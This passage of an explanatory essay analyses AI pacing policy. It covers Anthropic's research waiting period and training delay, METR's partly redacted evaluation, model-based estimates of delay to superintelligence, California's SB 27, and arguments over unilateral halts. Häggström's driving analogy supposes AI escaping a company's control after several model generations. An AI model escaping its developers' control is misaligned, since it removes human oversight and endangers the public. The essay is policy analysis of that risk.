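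Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on that material. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic withheld the analysis of bottlenecks, and thinks METR is implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

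Anthropic's reason for secrecy is fair, since publishing methods for faster research would defeat the purpose of a slowdown. But the secrecy means a speed limit would depend on trusting a few evaluators. They have shown some independence. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration". Nobody outside the company could have established this from the report alone.

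### Two or three days

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and has a mathematical model of how automated research might speed it up. In that model, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days.

The effect is so small because Anthropic has put off one training run without stopping its research. Staff can keep improving their data and methods, so the run that starts in January can be better than the one they would have started in November. The main loss is the help that the new model would have given to research in the meantime. If research went 6% slower for lack of it, a figure chosen here only to show the mechanism, the loss would be

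*42 days × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days.*

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. A defender of Anthropic could also reply that the company delayed the run to improve security and alignment, so the delay shouldn't be judged by how many days it postpones dangerous abilities. If the company fixes a serious weakness in those six weeks, the delay is worthwhile even if those abilities arrive on almost the same date. That is a good reply, but the benefit then depends entirely on work that outsiders cannot see unless the evaluators report on it.

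Waiting periods do more, because they apply again with each new model. Lifland estimated their effect on two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
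| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a wait of 60 days |

Lifland's figures are medians from very wide ranges. The two analyses also share a model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock explain that, as in the invented example above, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

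A delay of 126 days is worth something. At METR's latest rate, time horizons double in about 110 days, so on any given date the best models would be roughly one doubling behind where they would otherwise have been. But it is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait buys about 2.1 days of delay. At that ratio, a full year would require a wait of

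*365 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 174 days,*

and probably more, since the ratio was higher, about 2.6, for the shorter wait.

The wait could also help by letting safety researchers use each new model first, because Anthropic's commitment covers only research to improve the capabilities of later models. AI is already useful for some safety research. The blog Noahpinion describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in performance, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. One project is weak evidence about the field as a whole, and 14 days is not long to use such an advantage. Over 60 or 90 days, this head start might matter more than the delay itself.

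### Which models and which research?

Amodei's proposed wait would apply to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". If capabilities grow gradually, a company could avoid the wait by making many small updates, none significantly better than the last. A regulator would have to decide when the updates added up to a significant improvement, and Kaplan's objection to relying on loss means that no single score would be enough to determine this. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait applies to every improvement, however small, which he says is generous.

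Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, a Californian bill of December 2026, has a clearer trigger. Its waiting period would run from the developer's last change to a frontier model's weights, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Until the period ended, the developer could keep training the model, test it, serve it to customers or run it for safety and security, but could not use it internally to automate frontier research. The rule would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsoring organisations.

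The research is harder to define than the model because the same methods can improve both safety and capabilities. A test that shows where a model reasons badly helps with both, and filtering data can remove instructions for weapons or make a model better at mathematics. An evaluator inside the company could look at what a team was trying to do, but two evaluators might still classify the same experiment differently.

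SB 27 would also cap the share of a company's computing power that goes to frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. Lifland prefers caps of this kind to Amodei's idea of blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Enforcing a cap requires no judgement about whether one model is significantly better than another. However, accountants would have to distinguish research from customer service across a company's data centres, and the amount of computing power allowed for research would rise or fall with the company's total stock of chips.

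### Whether slowing is enough

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon, in fog too thick to see the edge. After the September essay, he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised that to 85. In his view, only stopping the car is safe. Even if AI escapes Anthropic's control only after six more generations of models, six waits would delay that by 84 days. This figure assumes that nothing advances during the waits, which is generous to Anthropic, as the example of the loop shows.

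The comparison fits a world in which abilities jump. Driving more slowly leaves the edge where it is, but it helps if the ground slopes before it drops, or if the passengers can use the extra time to find out where they are. Amodei's case depends on the second possibility, since he thinks researchers could learn a great deal in a year or two. Lifland doubts they could learn enough, and expects that making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while governments tried to negotiate an international slowdown. If those talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

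Others object to companies setting their own pace. A company that profits from moving fast is badly placed to judge how fast is safe, and the public that would bear the harm has no say in the decision. Lifland accepts that officials would have to make contested judgements about which models to block, because the science of assessing risk is immature, but thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the public interest against their own. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants the rules in law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also opposes using a federal law to stop states from going further, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the rules.

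The opposite worry, that lost momentum may never return, is a serious objection to a long halt but a weak one to Amodei's plan. During a long halt, skilled people leave, investors put their money elsewhere, and restrictions outlast the reasons for them, as the history of American nuclear power suggests. The harm is greater if AI would have cured diseases in the meantime. Under Amodei's plan, laboratories keep their staff and customers and continue to use their chips. If a 90-day wait turned out to be pointless, a legislature could repeal it and researchers could start using their newest model the next day.

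### What a company can do alone

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes making progress on safety, judging risks accurately, and holding back the development of capabilities when safety requires it, which he calls "capability restraint". A company can do much of the first two alone. By slowing down, Anthropic can repair its security, study its models, give evaluators access, and show competitors that a waiting period is workable. But it cannot hold back the whole frontier, because a competitor a few months behind would take the lead.

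Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop anyway. He holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do, and he sides with those who want companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Scott Alexander has argued against that position, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have defended it. A unilateral halt might shock governments into acting. If it did not, it would delay AI development only briefly, and the company would lose most of its influence over how its competitors build AI.

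A country can achieve more than a company, because a law binds all the competitors within its borders. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that American limits would slow China too. Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distill from, and worse models and algorithms to steal. This effect shrinks as Chinese developers rely more on their own research. A slowdown of many years would need an international agreement, because America's lead is much shorter than that.

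This helps explain the gap between what Anthropic does and what it recommends. Amodei wants everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, but his company waits only 14 on its own. Mowshowitz finds a similar tension in Amodei's wider strategy of keeping Anthropic near the front so that competitors will copy its safety practices. Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field, and that a company that is behind can still set an example, though a less powerful one. If so, Anthropic could wait longer than it does, though it would lose some of its lead.

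Anthropic has a commercial interest in the form a slowdown takes. A wait that covers only research lets a company keep selling its models, although Anthropic is also holding back new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. A law that slowed every company equally would tend to preserve the leaders' position, and Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic had gone public earlier in November at $83 a share. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the shares rose about 8% to $98.85 on the morning the second essay appeared. One morning's trading is slight evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect the speed limit to cost the company much.

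Before either essay appeared, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's call for an international mechanism to slow or pause AI, loosely modelled on missile treaties, was genuine. Anthropic has since accepted a wait and a training delay that it could have avoided. This is some evidence against his view, though neither has hurt the company much so far. A stronger test would be whether Anthropic supports a law requiring a wait long enough to cost it revenue, and whether it still does so when a competitor is about to overtake it.
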